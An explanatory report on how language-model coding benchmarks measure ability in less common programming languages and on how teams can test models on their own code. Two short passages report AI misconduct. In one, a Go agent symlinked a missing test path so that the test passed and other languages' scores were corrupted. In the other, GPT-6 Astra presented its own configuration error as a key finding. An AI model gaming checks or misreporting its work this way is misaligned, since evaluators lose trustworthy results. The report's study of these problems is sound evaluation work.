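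Used this way, the results add to the evidence that models with similar Python scores can differ widely in other languages. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini tied in Python at 42.3% and were almost level in Kotlin, but Opus 4.1 scored 28 points higher in Racket. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2 points apart in Python and 18 apart in Elixir. With about 200 problems per language, the standard error of each score is around 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain gaps of 18 or 28 points.

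The Elixir column has limits for this purpose too. Its easy problems do little to separate the best models, which all solve them, and problems translated from Python don't test the web frameworks that Elixir teams use every day. The LeetCode experiment doesn't test those frameworks either. Both tests use short programs, so they don't show whether a language's popularity matters more in larger ones.

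Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. Tencent has since released *AutoCodeBench-V2*, a set of 1,000 problems that it refined using leading closed models. An update in February 2026 fixed several bugs and raised every model's score, so bugs in the benchmark had caused some of the earlier failures.

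## Whole programs from a specification: MultiLangBench and the zstd experiment

AutoCodeBench and the LeetCode experiment used short programs, and a language's popularity might matter more in large ones. In 2026, OpenAI and the software engineer Dan Luu each had models write whole programs in many languages. OpenAI asked for a database engine, and Luu asked for a program that unpacks compressed files. Both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was current in August. It passed 27% of the tests on average in OpenAI's experiment and did poorly in obscure languages in Luu's. By October, two newer OpenAI models passed about 87% of the database tests.

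### One database engine in twenty languages

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced MultiLangBench on 19 October 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can build a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. The languages include OCaml, COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, but also Python and C. OpenAI says it did the work in response to feedback from developers and corporate customers that coding models often struggle in low-resource languages.

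SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. A compatible engine has to accept the same queries and return the same results. To list the ten customers who spent the most last month, for example, it has to parse the query, plan the steps, find the rows in storage, add up the amounts and sort them. It also has to leave the data intact if a change fails halfway. SQLite itself is roughly 150,000 lines of C, although an engine with only the common features can be much shorter.

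The score is the average share of tests passed across the 20 languages. The table shows it next to the same models' results on version 2.0 of JetBrains's Kotlin benchmark.

| Model | MultiLangBench: average test pass rate | Kotlin benchmark: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 70.7% |

The three models with both scores ranked in the same order on both tests. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra on each, but Luna, by far the cheapest of the three, trailed Astra by 16 points in Kotlin and by 47 on the database. A buyer with only the Kotlin results would have badly underestimated how much worse Luna is at building a large program.

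### How much an average over languages can show

GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.8% is an average that includes Python and C, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse in rare languages. That requires comparing its scores in each language. If it also passed about 27% of the tests in Python and C, the low average would reflect the difficulty of the project, not the rarity of the languages.

Suppose five of the 20 languages are popular. A model that passed 90% of the tests in those five and 5.7% in each of the other 15 would average 26.8%. A model that passed 30% in the popular languages and 25.7% in the others would have the same average. The drop-off between popular and other languages is 84 percentage points for the first model and 4 for the second.

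The averages do limit what the scores in individual languages could be. GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 26.8% across 20 languages gives a total of 536 points. Eleven scores of 50% would already total 550, so it must have passed fewer than half of the tests in at least ten languages. By the same arithmetic, Astra fell below half in at most five. Astra's total was 1,212 points higher than Sol's, and a single language can add at most 100, so scores must have improved in at least 13 of the 20 languages, and a few rare languages can't account for the gain.

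News coverage gave the less common languages more prominence than they have in the score. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, called MultiLangBench a "20-language COBOL and Fortran coding benchmark". Those two languages make up a tenth of the average, so a model could fail every test in both and still reach 87.4% by passing about 97% in the other 18. This is very unlikely for Astra, but a bank that cares about COBOL still needs to see the separate COBOL score.

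The size of the project may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low average. A model can finish a smaller program even in a very rare language. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older OpenAI model, completed most of the SWE-AGI programs in MoonBit, although being able to run some of the tests probably helped.

### Tests passed and programs that work

MultiLangBench's headline figure is the share of tests passed, so unlike pass@1, it gives credit for a partly working database. This is reasonable because the project is so large that few attempts would be perfect. Astra's 87.4% is the average share of tests its databases passed, not the share of languages in which it succeeded. On average, the databases failed about one test in eight, which is too many for production use.

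Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *NL2Repo-Pro* that when many tests exercise the same easy feature, the pass rate can overstate how much of a large program works. If 60 of 100 tests run simple queries and five check recovery after a crash, a database engine that loses data in every crash can still score 95%.

The pass rate can also understate a model's ability. Nearly every test of a database starts by creating a table, so one mistake in that command makes nearly every test fail, however good the rest of the code is. In a compiled language, a single type error stops the program from compiling, so every test fails. Scores on such a project may therefore jump when a model gets slightly more reliable, because avoiding one mistake can turn a program that fails nearly every test into one that passes most of them.

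In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write a new code base with the same behavior. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which describes a revised set of 50 tasks, reports both the average share of tests passed and the share of programs that pass every test.

### One well-known project

Twenty languages may look like twenty pieces of evidence, but they all share one project. If a model happens to be good or bad at databases, the effect appears in all 20 scores and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose that a model's score varies by 15 points (one standard deviation) from project to project, and by a further 10 points from language to language within a project. As an estimate of the model's general ability, an average over 20 languages on one project has an error of

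√(15² + 10²/20) = 15.2 points

An average over 20 different projects, each in a different language, would have an error of

√((15² + 10²)/20) = 4.0 points

Using a single project has the advantage of keeping the task's difficulty nearly the same in every language. NL2Repo-Pro instead has 150 tasks from real libraries with a median of 74,000 lines of code, but it covers only five languages.

SQLite is also an unusually well-known project, and the models have very probably seen its source code, documentation and public discussions of its design in training. A model could therefore reuse the C version's design in Fortran or OCaml and do less of the design work itself, which it couldn't do with a company's private software. The scores may overstate performance in less common languages in general, and the drop-off between languages may be smaller than on an unfamiliar project.

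ProgramBench also includes SQLite, but Vetto disputes that earlier exposure means recall, arguing that a model that has read a program's code may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behavior. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other. The argument is plausible for exact code but weaker for the overall design, which textbooks and SQLite's own documentation explain at length.

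OpenAI also designed the test, chose the project and ran the test on its own models. A company is more likely to publish a benchmark if its new models do well on it, so the improvement may be larger on MultiLangBench than on similar tests OpenAI could have chosen. The scores don't show how models from Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developers compare.

### The same two models on other coding tests

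GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 60.6 points apart on MultiLangBench but only slightly apart on several better-known tests. The other scores in the table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLangBench | 26.8 | 87.4 | 60.6 |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 42.7 | 63.9 | 21.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
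| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5 | 53.3 | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 60.6 | 64.5 | 3.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65.1 | 67.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

A buyer who looked at DeepSWE or the Coding Agent Index would have concluded that the two models were almost equally good programmers. That conclusion would have seriously misled a team about to build a large program in Fortran or COBOL. The small gains are also uncertain, because the announcement gives each model's best score at any effort setting. On FrontierCode, Astra also received instructions about writing clean code, which may account for some of its lead.

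More training in the less common languages would explain the pattern, and OpenAI says customer feedback about those languages guided the work. Companies have an incentive to train for whatever they report, and at least at OpenAI, that would now include COBOL and Fortran.

Better performance on long jobs would also explain it. The tests with gains of about 20 points include Terminal-Bench, where agents work through tasks on a command line. Astra also scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent writing a database in any language has to remember how it stored the tables, or the database won't work.

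Luna's result fits a mixture of the two explanations. Luna beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 13.5 points despite being a cheap, small model, so something in the newer generation's training probably helped. But its score was less than half of Astra's, so training data in rare languages can't have been enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's Python score on the same database would help separate the explanations. A score near 27% would favor the explanation based on long jobs, and a score near 90% would favor the one based on languages.

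Whatever caused the weakness, findings of it were soon out of date. A team that found in August that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't build a large program in Fortran would have had reason to repeat the test by October.

### Moving COBOL programs to another language

OpenAI's announcement also introduced a COBOL migration test, in which a model has to move an existing program to another language without changing its behavior. COBOL dates from 1959, but OpenAI cites IBM's estimates that it still supports more than 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person credit card transactions and 95% of cash machine transactions.

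Preserving a program's behavior in a new language is hard. Suppose a bank's COBOL program charges 1.5% monthly interest on a balance of $1,234.56. The exact amount is $18.5184. COBOL drops digits that don't fit unless the programmer asks for rounding, so the program charges $18.51. A new version in Java that rounds to the nearest cent charges $18.52. The new code looks correct, and the bank might even prefer its result today, but the accounts no longer match the old ones. As OpenAI notes, the documentation of such systems is often incomplete, the original developers have left, and some business rules exist only in the code.

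The migration test differs from MultiLangBench because the model has to understand COBOL but writes the new program in another language, as in the FrontierSWE task that moves a physics program from Fortran to Rust. A model could read COBOL well and still write it badly. A bank needs both skills if it plans to maintain its COBOL for another decade, but only the reading skill if it wants to leave COBOL.

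MultiLangBench's 87.4% gives little support to the claim in Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. The score covers new programs written to imitate a well-documented public one, whereas a bank's code is private, old and often undocumented.

A test of maintenance would be closer to the daily work. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) introduced *Legacy-Bench*, a benchmark of engineering tasks in older languages, including COBOL, Fortran and Java 7. They work at Factory, which sells coding agents, so they too have a commercial interest. They overstate when they argue that every major benchmark for coding agents tests modern Python and JavaScript, since SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine languages. However, none of its tasks are in COBOL or Fortran.

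### A zstd decoder in many languages

MultiLangBench's average lets readers compare models but not languages. In August 2026, Luu's *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* used a single model to compare many languages. Luu wanted to check a popular claim that agents use fewer tokens, and so cost less, in dynamic languages than in static ones. A static language such as Rust or Go checks the types of values before a program runs, while a dynamic one such as Python or Ruby checks them as the program runs.

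Much of the support for the claim came from a blog post by Martin Alderson, which Google's AI summaries repeated. Alderson counted the tokens in solutions to problems from Rosetta Code, a site that shows the same small tasks in many languages. The C solutions used 2.6 times as many tokens as those in Clojure, a concise dynamic language. Solutions in J, an even denser language that works on whole tables of numbers at once, averaged 70 tokens, compared with 109 in Clojure.

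Luu objected that a problem with a 70-token solution is hardly a problem. Most of the work in such a task is writing out the answer. In a larger task, an agent also has to read, plan, test and repair, and shorter code saves little of that work.

For a larger task, Luu chose zstd, a widely used format for compressing files. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a complete decoder, which restores the original file, from the published standard and its list of corrections. The agents worked in a container without internet access and never saw the tests. These covered cases that a programmer could derive fairly easily from the standard, rather than being designed to find rare bugs. Luu ran the task in each language at two effort settings, medium and ultra, and recorded correctness, cost and time.

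Luu wrote down predictions before looking at the results, which makes it harder to find a pattern afterwards and call it expected.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The general claim about dynamic languages won't hold | 95% | Dynamic languages did better at medium effort, but results were mixed at ultra |
| Static languages will do somewhat better at ultra effort | 60% | A couple of static languages did best, with more static than dynamic ones among the better results |
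| Dense, unusual languages such as J won't keep their lead | 98% | Obscure languages did poorly |

Taken alone, the medium-effort results would have seemed to confirm Alderson's claim, since the common dynamic languages were, as a group, cheaper and more correct than the common static ones. The same model on the same task did not show this pattern at ultra effort. Comparisons between languages, like those between models, therefore depend on the harness and effort level, a problem that also made JetBrains's first Kotlin results hard to interpret.

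Luu expected static languages to gain because their compilers report mistakes early, so an agent with time to act on the reports could benefit. The result fits that idea but only weakly supports it. Luu had also seen OpenAI's Codex repeatedly make the same mistake in Rust and fix it each time after the compiler reported it, which wastes much of the benefit.

### Popularity and practice tasks

Luu also found that languages more popular on GitHub tended to have more correct and cheaper solutions, though the correlation was weak to moderate. That description usually means a correlation between about 0.2 and 0.5, in which case popularity would account for between 4% (0.2²) and 25% (0.5²) of the variation between languages.

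The estimate is also imprecise because it covers few languages. For example, a correlation of 0.4 across 20 languages has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.72, which includes zero. The result is consistent with Multi-LCB, where scores only loosely followed the amount of public code, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

The large ratios in Alderson's test mostly disappeared in the zstd task, except in assembly and the relatively obscure languages, where the results were much worse. The poor result in assembly may have nothing to do with the amount of training data. Assembly code has to spell out each processor instruction, so writing a decoder in it takes far more work for a human too.

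AI companies now generate large numbers of automatically graded practice tasks and train models on them by reinforcement learning. Luu suspects that they make far fewer of these synthetic tasks, and possibly none, in obscure languages. If so, models are at a disadvantage in those languages because they get little practice in them, as well as because there is little public code to learn from.

In the Agnostics experiments, practice of this kind helped a small model a lot in Lua but less in OCaml, so it may not make up for very little initial exposure. Outsiders can't check the conjecture for the leading models because the companies don't publish how many practice tasks they make in each language.

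Some languages may also be poorly suited to the task. A decoder reads a stream of bits and updates its state after each piece, while J works best when a program applies one operation to a whole table. A skilled human might need longer to write a zstd decoder in J than in Go. Luu's results don't separate the effect of this poor fit from the effect of too little training on a language.

If AI companies started making practice tasks in a neglected language, scores in that language could rise abruptly, much as they did on MultiLangBench after OpenAI's customers complained. Such a rise would be consistent with the conjecture, but a general improvement in long jobs would produce a similar one.

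After the decoder, Luu used a very different task based on Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. A second task was necessary because even closely related tasks can give different results. When Luu had earlier asked agents to speed up bzip2 compression and decompression, the results for the two differed significantly. Showing that one kind of language is generally better for agents would require many tasks, but a few are enough to show that such a claim doesn't always hold.

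### How one agent changed another language's score

The other comparison people cited for dynamic languages was ai-coding-lang-bench, by a developer with the username mame. Luu found a scoring error in it that was unrelated to any language.

One test tried to run a program at a path that didn't exist, so it failed however good the agent's code was. The Rust program failed it. Later, the agent working in Go hit the same problem and created a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, from the missing path to its own program, which made the test pass. The link stayed in place, so when the scoring software reached the remaining languages, they passed too because it ran the Go program instead of theirs.

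The scoring software tested Rust before the Go agent created the link, so the published results showed failures in Rust, and mame tried to explain what they meant about the language. If the order had been different, another language would have looked unreliable.

The Go agent may not have intended to cheat. It found that a file was missing and supplied one, as a programmer might with a broken installation. The fault was in the setup, which let one agent's changes affect the next agent's score. A fresh container for each run would have kept the change from carrying over, and the failures would have appeared in every language that didn't work around the bad path. Testing the setup early with a known working program would also have exposed the error.

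Comparisons between models have the same weakness if the runs share files. These errors are hard to see in a table of scores because a false pass looks the same as a real one. Luu expects the zstd test to have flaws too, arguing that it is very easy to build a test that doesn't measure what its creator thinks it does.

### Where the two experiments agree

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model in both experiments, and the two sets of results don't contradict each other. It passed fewer than half of the tests in at least ten languages on the database, and it did poorly in obscure languages on the decoder. Luu's result is more direct evidence that models do worse in rarer languages, because it compares languages on the same task, whereas OpenAI's average can't show whether they do.

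In Luu's experiment, results for the mainstream languages were fairly close together, and the large losses were among the obscure ones. Giagnorio and colleagues found a similar pattern for single functions. If the database scores followed this pattern, GPT-5.6 Sol's average would combine some respectable results with many very low ones. But a database is a much larger job than a decoder, so the model may have struggled with it even in C.

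Both tasks also have a well-known public version in C that the model could have partly memorized. The results are therefore better evidence of how well it can rebuild familiar software in another language than of how well it can write original software in that language.

A third set of whole programs fits the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Vaughan (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents built 34 chess engines in a wide range of languages. Engines in mainstream compiled languages reached about 1,900 to 2,200 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. The engine in the database language SQL reached about 1,120. A chess engine plays better when it can examine more positions per second. SQL would be far slower than C++ at this even if an expert wrote the engine, so the lower rating doesn't show that the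 agents wrote worse code in SQL.

Cost is a better measure of how much difficulty the agents had. Engines in C, C++ and Rust took 3 to 33 prompts and cost $20 to $113, while those in a group that included COBOL, Brainfuck and the typesetting language LaTeX took 25 to 55 prompts and cost $60 to $480. Less than 30% of the prompts were for fixing bugs in the mainstream group, compared with more than 40% in the other. But Vaughan also puts the total cost of all 34 engines at about $680. If one engine cost $480, that would leave about $6 for each of the others, so the total and the ranges can't be measuring the same thing. The figures are also hard to apply to a bank's COBOL code, because they group COBOL with an esoteric language like Brainfuck.

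None of these experiments compares models from different companies in a less common language, so they don't show whether the best model in Python would also be the best at writing a whole program in OCaml or COBOL. Repeating the zstd test with GPT-6 Astra would at least show whether the gain on MultiLangBench extends to another program, and whether the model now does as well in the obscure languages as in the others.

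## How to choose a model for a less common language

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra state of the art in software engineering when it launched the model in September 2026. A team that maintains OCaml code can infer from this that Astra is the best model for its work only if benchmark scores reflect a general ability to program, that ability carries over to OCaml, and success on test tasks predicts success on the team's own code. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

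### From a benchmark lead to real work

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality, which they can't measure directly. They call such a quantity a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well AI researchers check construct validity. They found that 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence of it, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't cover many of the tests in current model announcements.

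General coding ability may not be a single skill. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six popular languages on six kinds of coding task. Across the 54 combinations of model and language, the rank correlations between pairs of task types ranged from 0.16 to 0.74. The lowest was between using programming interfaces correctly and understanding what code is for, so success at one was a weak predictor of success at the other. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, but even in popular languages, the best model for one kind of task may not be the best for another.

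Two further checks help show whether ability in one language is the same as ability in another. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces these checks to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. If programming were one ability regardless of language, Python scores should predict Kotlin scores about as well as Rust scores do. In Multi-LCB, Rust scores predicted Kotlin scores much better than Python scores did, so the Python scores partly measured something else, probably specialized training in Python.

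Models also differ more from each other in some languages than in others. In *AutoCodeBench*, several models' average scores ranged from 50.4% to 53.8% over Python, C++, Java and C#, but from 45.3% to 62.0% over Racket, Shell, Elixir and TypeScript. The benchmark's weak filter for easy problems may explain part of the wider range. Even with two popular languages, models can differ in which one they handle better. *OJBench* (2025) found that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved significantly more contest problems in C++ than in Python, while Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did much better in Python.

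The last assumption is that test tasks predict real work (predictive validity). The research group Epoch AI examined this by giving models its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

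The models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on open-ended ones, so a software team might see a smaller gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. But the gap hasn't closed with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

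### What a combined index hides

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To calculate an index for software engineering alone, Epoch keeps each benchmark's D and α fixed and finds the value of C that best fits the model's scores on the software engineering benchmarks. A model with a software engineering index of 164 therefore does as well on those benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 164.

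The general and software engineering indexes rank the leading models of September 2026 in opposite orders. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a general index of 166 and Fable 5.1 one of 164. In software engineering, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra's record score of 170 in mathematics contributes a lot to its overall lead. A software team that chose by the general index would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

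These differences are small. In Epoch AI's data on earlier leading models, the 90% intervals for the general index are about three to five points wide, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance. The reversal is more credible because it fits a pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude models had done better in software engineering than their general index scores would predict.

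A newer benchmark shows a similar split. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but the researchers describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering.

The weight an index gives to coding determines how much weak coding lowers a model's score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, weighted coding at 20% in the September 2026 version of its Intelligence Index. A model that scores ten points lower than a rival on coding loses two points on the index, which it can regain by scoring 2.5 points higher on everything else.

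A software engineering index has the same problem, because it combines results from whichever languages its benchmarks cover. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks before it calculates a model's index for a domain, and most less common languages lack two public tests with results for current models. Epoch also warns that a highly specialized model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A model with extra training in Gleam, for example, might be the best choice for a Gleam team and still rank low.

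### When a general benchmark is enough

A team doesn't always need its own test. Suppose each model's OCaml score is its Python score minus a drop-off, and drop-offs vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two models' drop-offs then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how often the model that leads in Python also leads in OCaml.

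| Lead in Python | Chance of leading in OCaml if drop-offs vary by 10 points | Chance if drop-offs vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% | 61% |
| 10 points | 76% | 92% |
| 20 points | 92% | 99.8% |
| 30 points | 98% | over 99.9% |

A model with a two-point lead in Python is only slightly more likely than not to lead in a less common language, but with a 20-point lead a team can usually trust the Python ranking. Leads that large mostly separate strong models from weak or outdated ones, so general benchmarks are good for making a shortlist. These estimates somewhat overstate how reliable the Python ranking is, because in Multi-LCB a few models' scores dropped far more than a normal distribution would predict, and models tied in Python were far apart in Kotlin.

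The right-hand column is more realistic when the language resembles a popular one, since models can reuse more of what they learned from that language. It is also more realistic when the model works with a compiler, because tool calling helps most in low-resource languages and can narrow the gaps between models. A Kotlin team whose agent can run the project's build therefore has more reason to trust a general ranking than an OCaml team that wants code completion without compiler feedback.

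Some evidence suggests that rankings are also stable across different kinds of program. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild existing programs, the models ranked in largely the same order whether the original was written in C/C++, Go or Rust. But the models could choose which language to write in, and they chose Python in 36% of runs, so this is weak evidence about writing in the other languages.

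General scores are a poor guide when the best candidates are only a few points apart, when the language has little public code, or when the work depends on private libraries that are in no model's training data. In those cases a team learns more from a small test on its own code.

### A private test

The team's version history is a good source of tasks. For each task, a developer picks a finished change, such as a bug fix or a small feature, restores the code from before it, and writes the request as a colleague would have received it. The tests that came with the change can then check the model's version. Before running any model, the developer should confirm that the old code fails these tests and the original change passes them. A second developer should also check that the tests would accept a different correct solution, since many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

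The changes that are easiest to set up as test tasks may not resemble the rest of a team's work. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and note that a small, well-designed set of tasks can have higher construct validity than a large one. A team could list its changes from the past year, group them by type of work, and draw at random from each group, so that if a third of the work is maintaining build scripts, about a third of the tasks are too.

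The tasks have to stay private, or later models may train on them. The team should check that its contract stops the AI company from training on its code, and should remove the later version history from the test environment so that an agent can't look up the fix. If the code is open source, the team can limit the tasks to changes made after the models' training data ends. Professional testers also use private material, which now makes up 45% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, up from 40% in the previous version.

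The team should fix each model's setup, because the harness and effort setting can greatly change a score. In an extreme case, EconoTimes (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the test operator's standard harness, and 99.9% with a different harness and effort setting. The team should use the harness, effort setting and time limit that its developers would use, and start each run in a fresh container. If the models run in different harnesses, the team can't tell from the test which model is better, but that doesn't matter if it would buy the model and harness together.

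In addition to running tests, a developer who doesn't know which model wrote the code should review each solution, record how long the review took, and decide whether to accept, correct or reject the code. This catches unidiomatic OCaml that tests miss, and review time can matter more than the price of the model. In a September comparison of coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost $7.09 per task at the "max" effort setting, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 for the same score. That saves just under $5 per task, but if a developer's time costs $90 an hour, an extra five minutes of review costs $7.50.

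The team should repeat the test after each major model release and rerun its current model at the same time, because harnesses change too. It also helps to hold back about a quarter of the tasks. If a team tests five models and picks the winner, some of that model's lead is probably luck. Running the top two on the unused tasks gives a fairer comparison.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a team runs models A and B once each on 100 OCaml tasks. A solves 70 and B solves 62.

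| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 52 | 18 |
| A fails the task | 10 | 20 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two systems on the same items. Like the task-by-task comparison of the Kotlin agents, it uses only the tasks on which the models had different results, here 28. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test. For two equally good models, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, is

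p = 2 × [C(28, 18) + C(28, 19) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.18

Two equally good models would therefore produce a split like this in almost one comparison in five, so the eight-point lead may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in B's favor to 18 points in A's favor.

The team should still consider the result. If the two models cost the same and their code takes equally long to review, A is the better choice, and the team loses little if that choice turns out to be wrong. But if A costs several times as much, the team should have stronger evidence before paying for it.

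A team can work out in advance how many tasks it needs, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. For two models on the same tasks, a good approximation is

n = 7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of tasks on which the models have different results and g is the gap the team wants to detect. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. In the example, d is 0.28 and g is 0.08, so n is about 340. A 15-point gap would need about 100 tasks and a four-point gap about 1,400.

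Doubling the test to 200 tasks may not be enough. A split of 36 to 20 would bring p just under 0.05, but even if A really is eight points better, the observed gap would be smaller than that about half the time. Using the same tasks for both models also matters, because the team would need about 550 tasks per model if each had its own random set.

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. Suppose that half of the variation in the example comes from luck in individual runs and half from real differences in which tasks suit each model. With five runs per task, the team would need about 200 tasks instead of 340. Even with unlimited runs it would need about 170, because more runs of the same tasks don't measure how the models would do on other tasks. In the analysis, the team should average the five runs for each task rather than count them as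 separate tasks. It can then compare the models' averages with a paired t-test, which works for results that aren't simply right or wrong.

Few teams have time to prepare 340 tasks. At two hours each, that would take 680 hours, or about four months of one developer's time. Thirty tasks would take a week and a half, but could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 25 to 30 points. A test of that size is still useful for a less common language, where models with similar general scores have differed by more than that. If it shows no clear winner, the team will at least have ruled out a very large difference and can choose by price and review time.

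### Supporting a claim of general coding ability

AI companies could spare many teams this work by publishing more detailed results. A company that claims its model is good at coding in general should report a score for each language, with the number of tasks and a confidence interval, not just a pooled average. Ideally, the scores would come from a parallel benchmark. The company should also report the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts, the time limit and whether the model had internet access.

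The company should also disclose which languages it targeted in training. A high score in a language with thousands of synthetic practice tasks is useful to people who use that language, but it is poor evidence of performance in languages that had none. The checklist by Bean and colleagues covers much of the rest. They ask benchmark developers to define what they are measuring, state what they have left out, measure each component separately and check for contamination. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped.

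One objection to testing every language is that the results would not justify the cost. Raihan and colleagues found 646 languages in public code, and many have hardly any users. Running 300 tasks three times in each would take about 580,000 runs. A large AI company could easily pay for that at a dollar per run, but it would also need experts to check the tests in hundreds of languages. The results would also include many false alarms. Even if a model were equally good in 100 languages, a test at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about five of them as different. When scores in two languages are as closely related as those in Kotlin and Rust, testing the second adds little.

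Testing a well-chosen sample of languages would avoid most of the cost of testing every one. An independent tester could group languages by type and by how much public code they have, then pick a few at random from each group after the company has finished training the model. The company couldn't have prepared for those specific languages, so the model's average score on them would be fair evidence of how it performs in untested languages. A COBOL team still couldn't tell from that average how well the model does in COBOL. A company that doesn't want to pay for a sample can make a narrower claim that needs much less evidence, such as that its model leads on issue-resolution tasks in Python and TypeScript.
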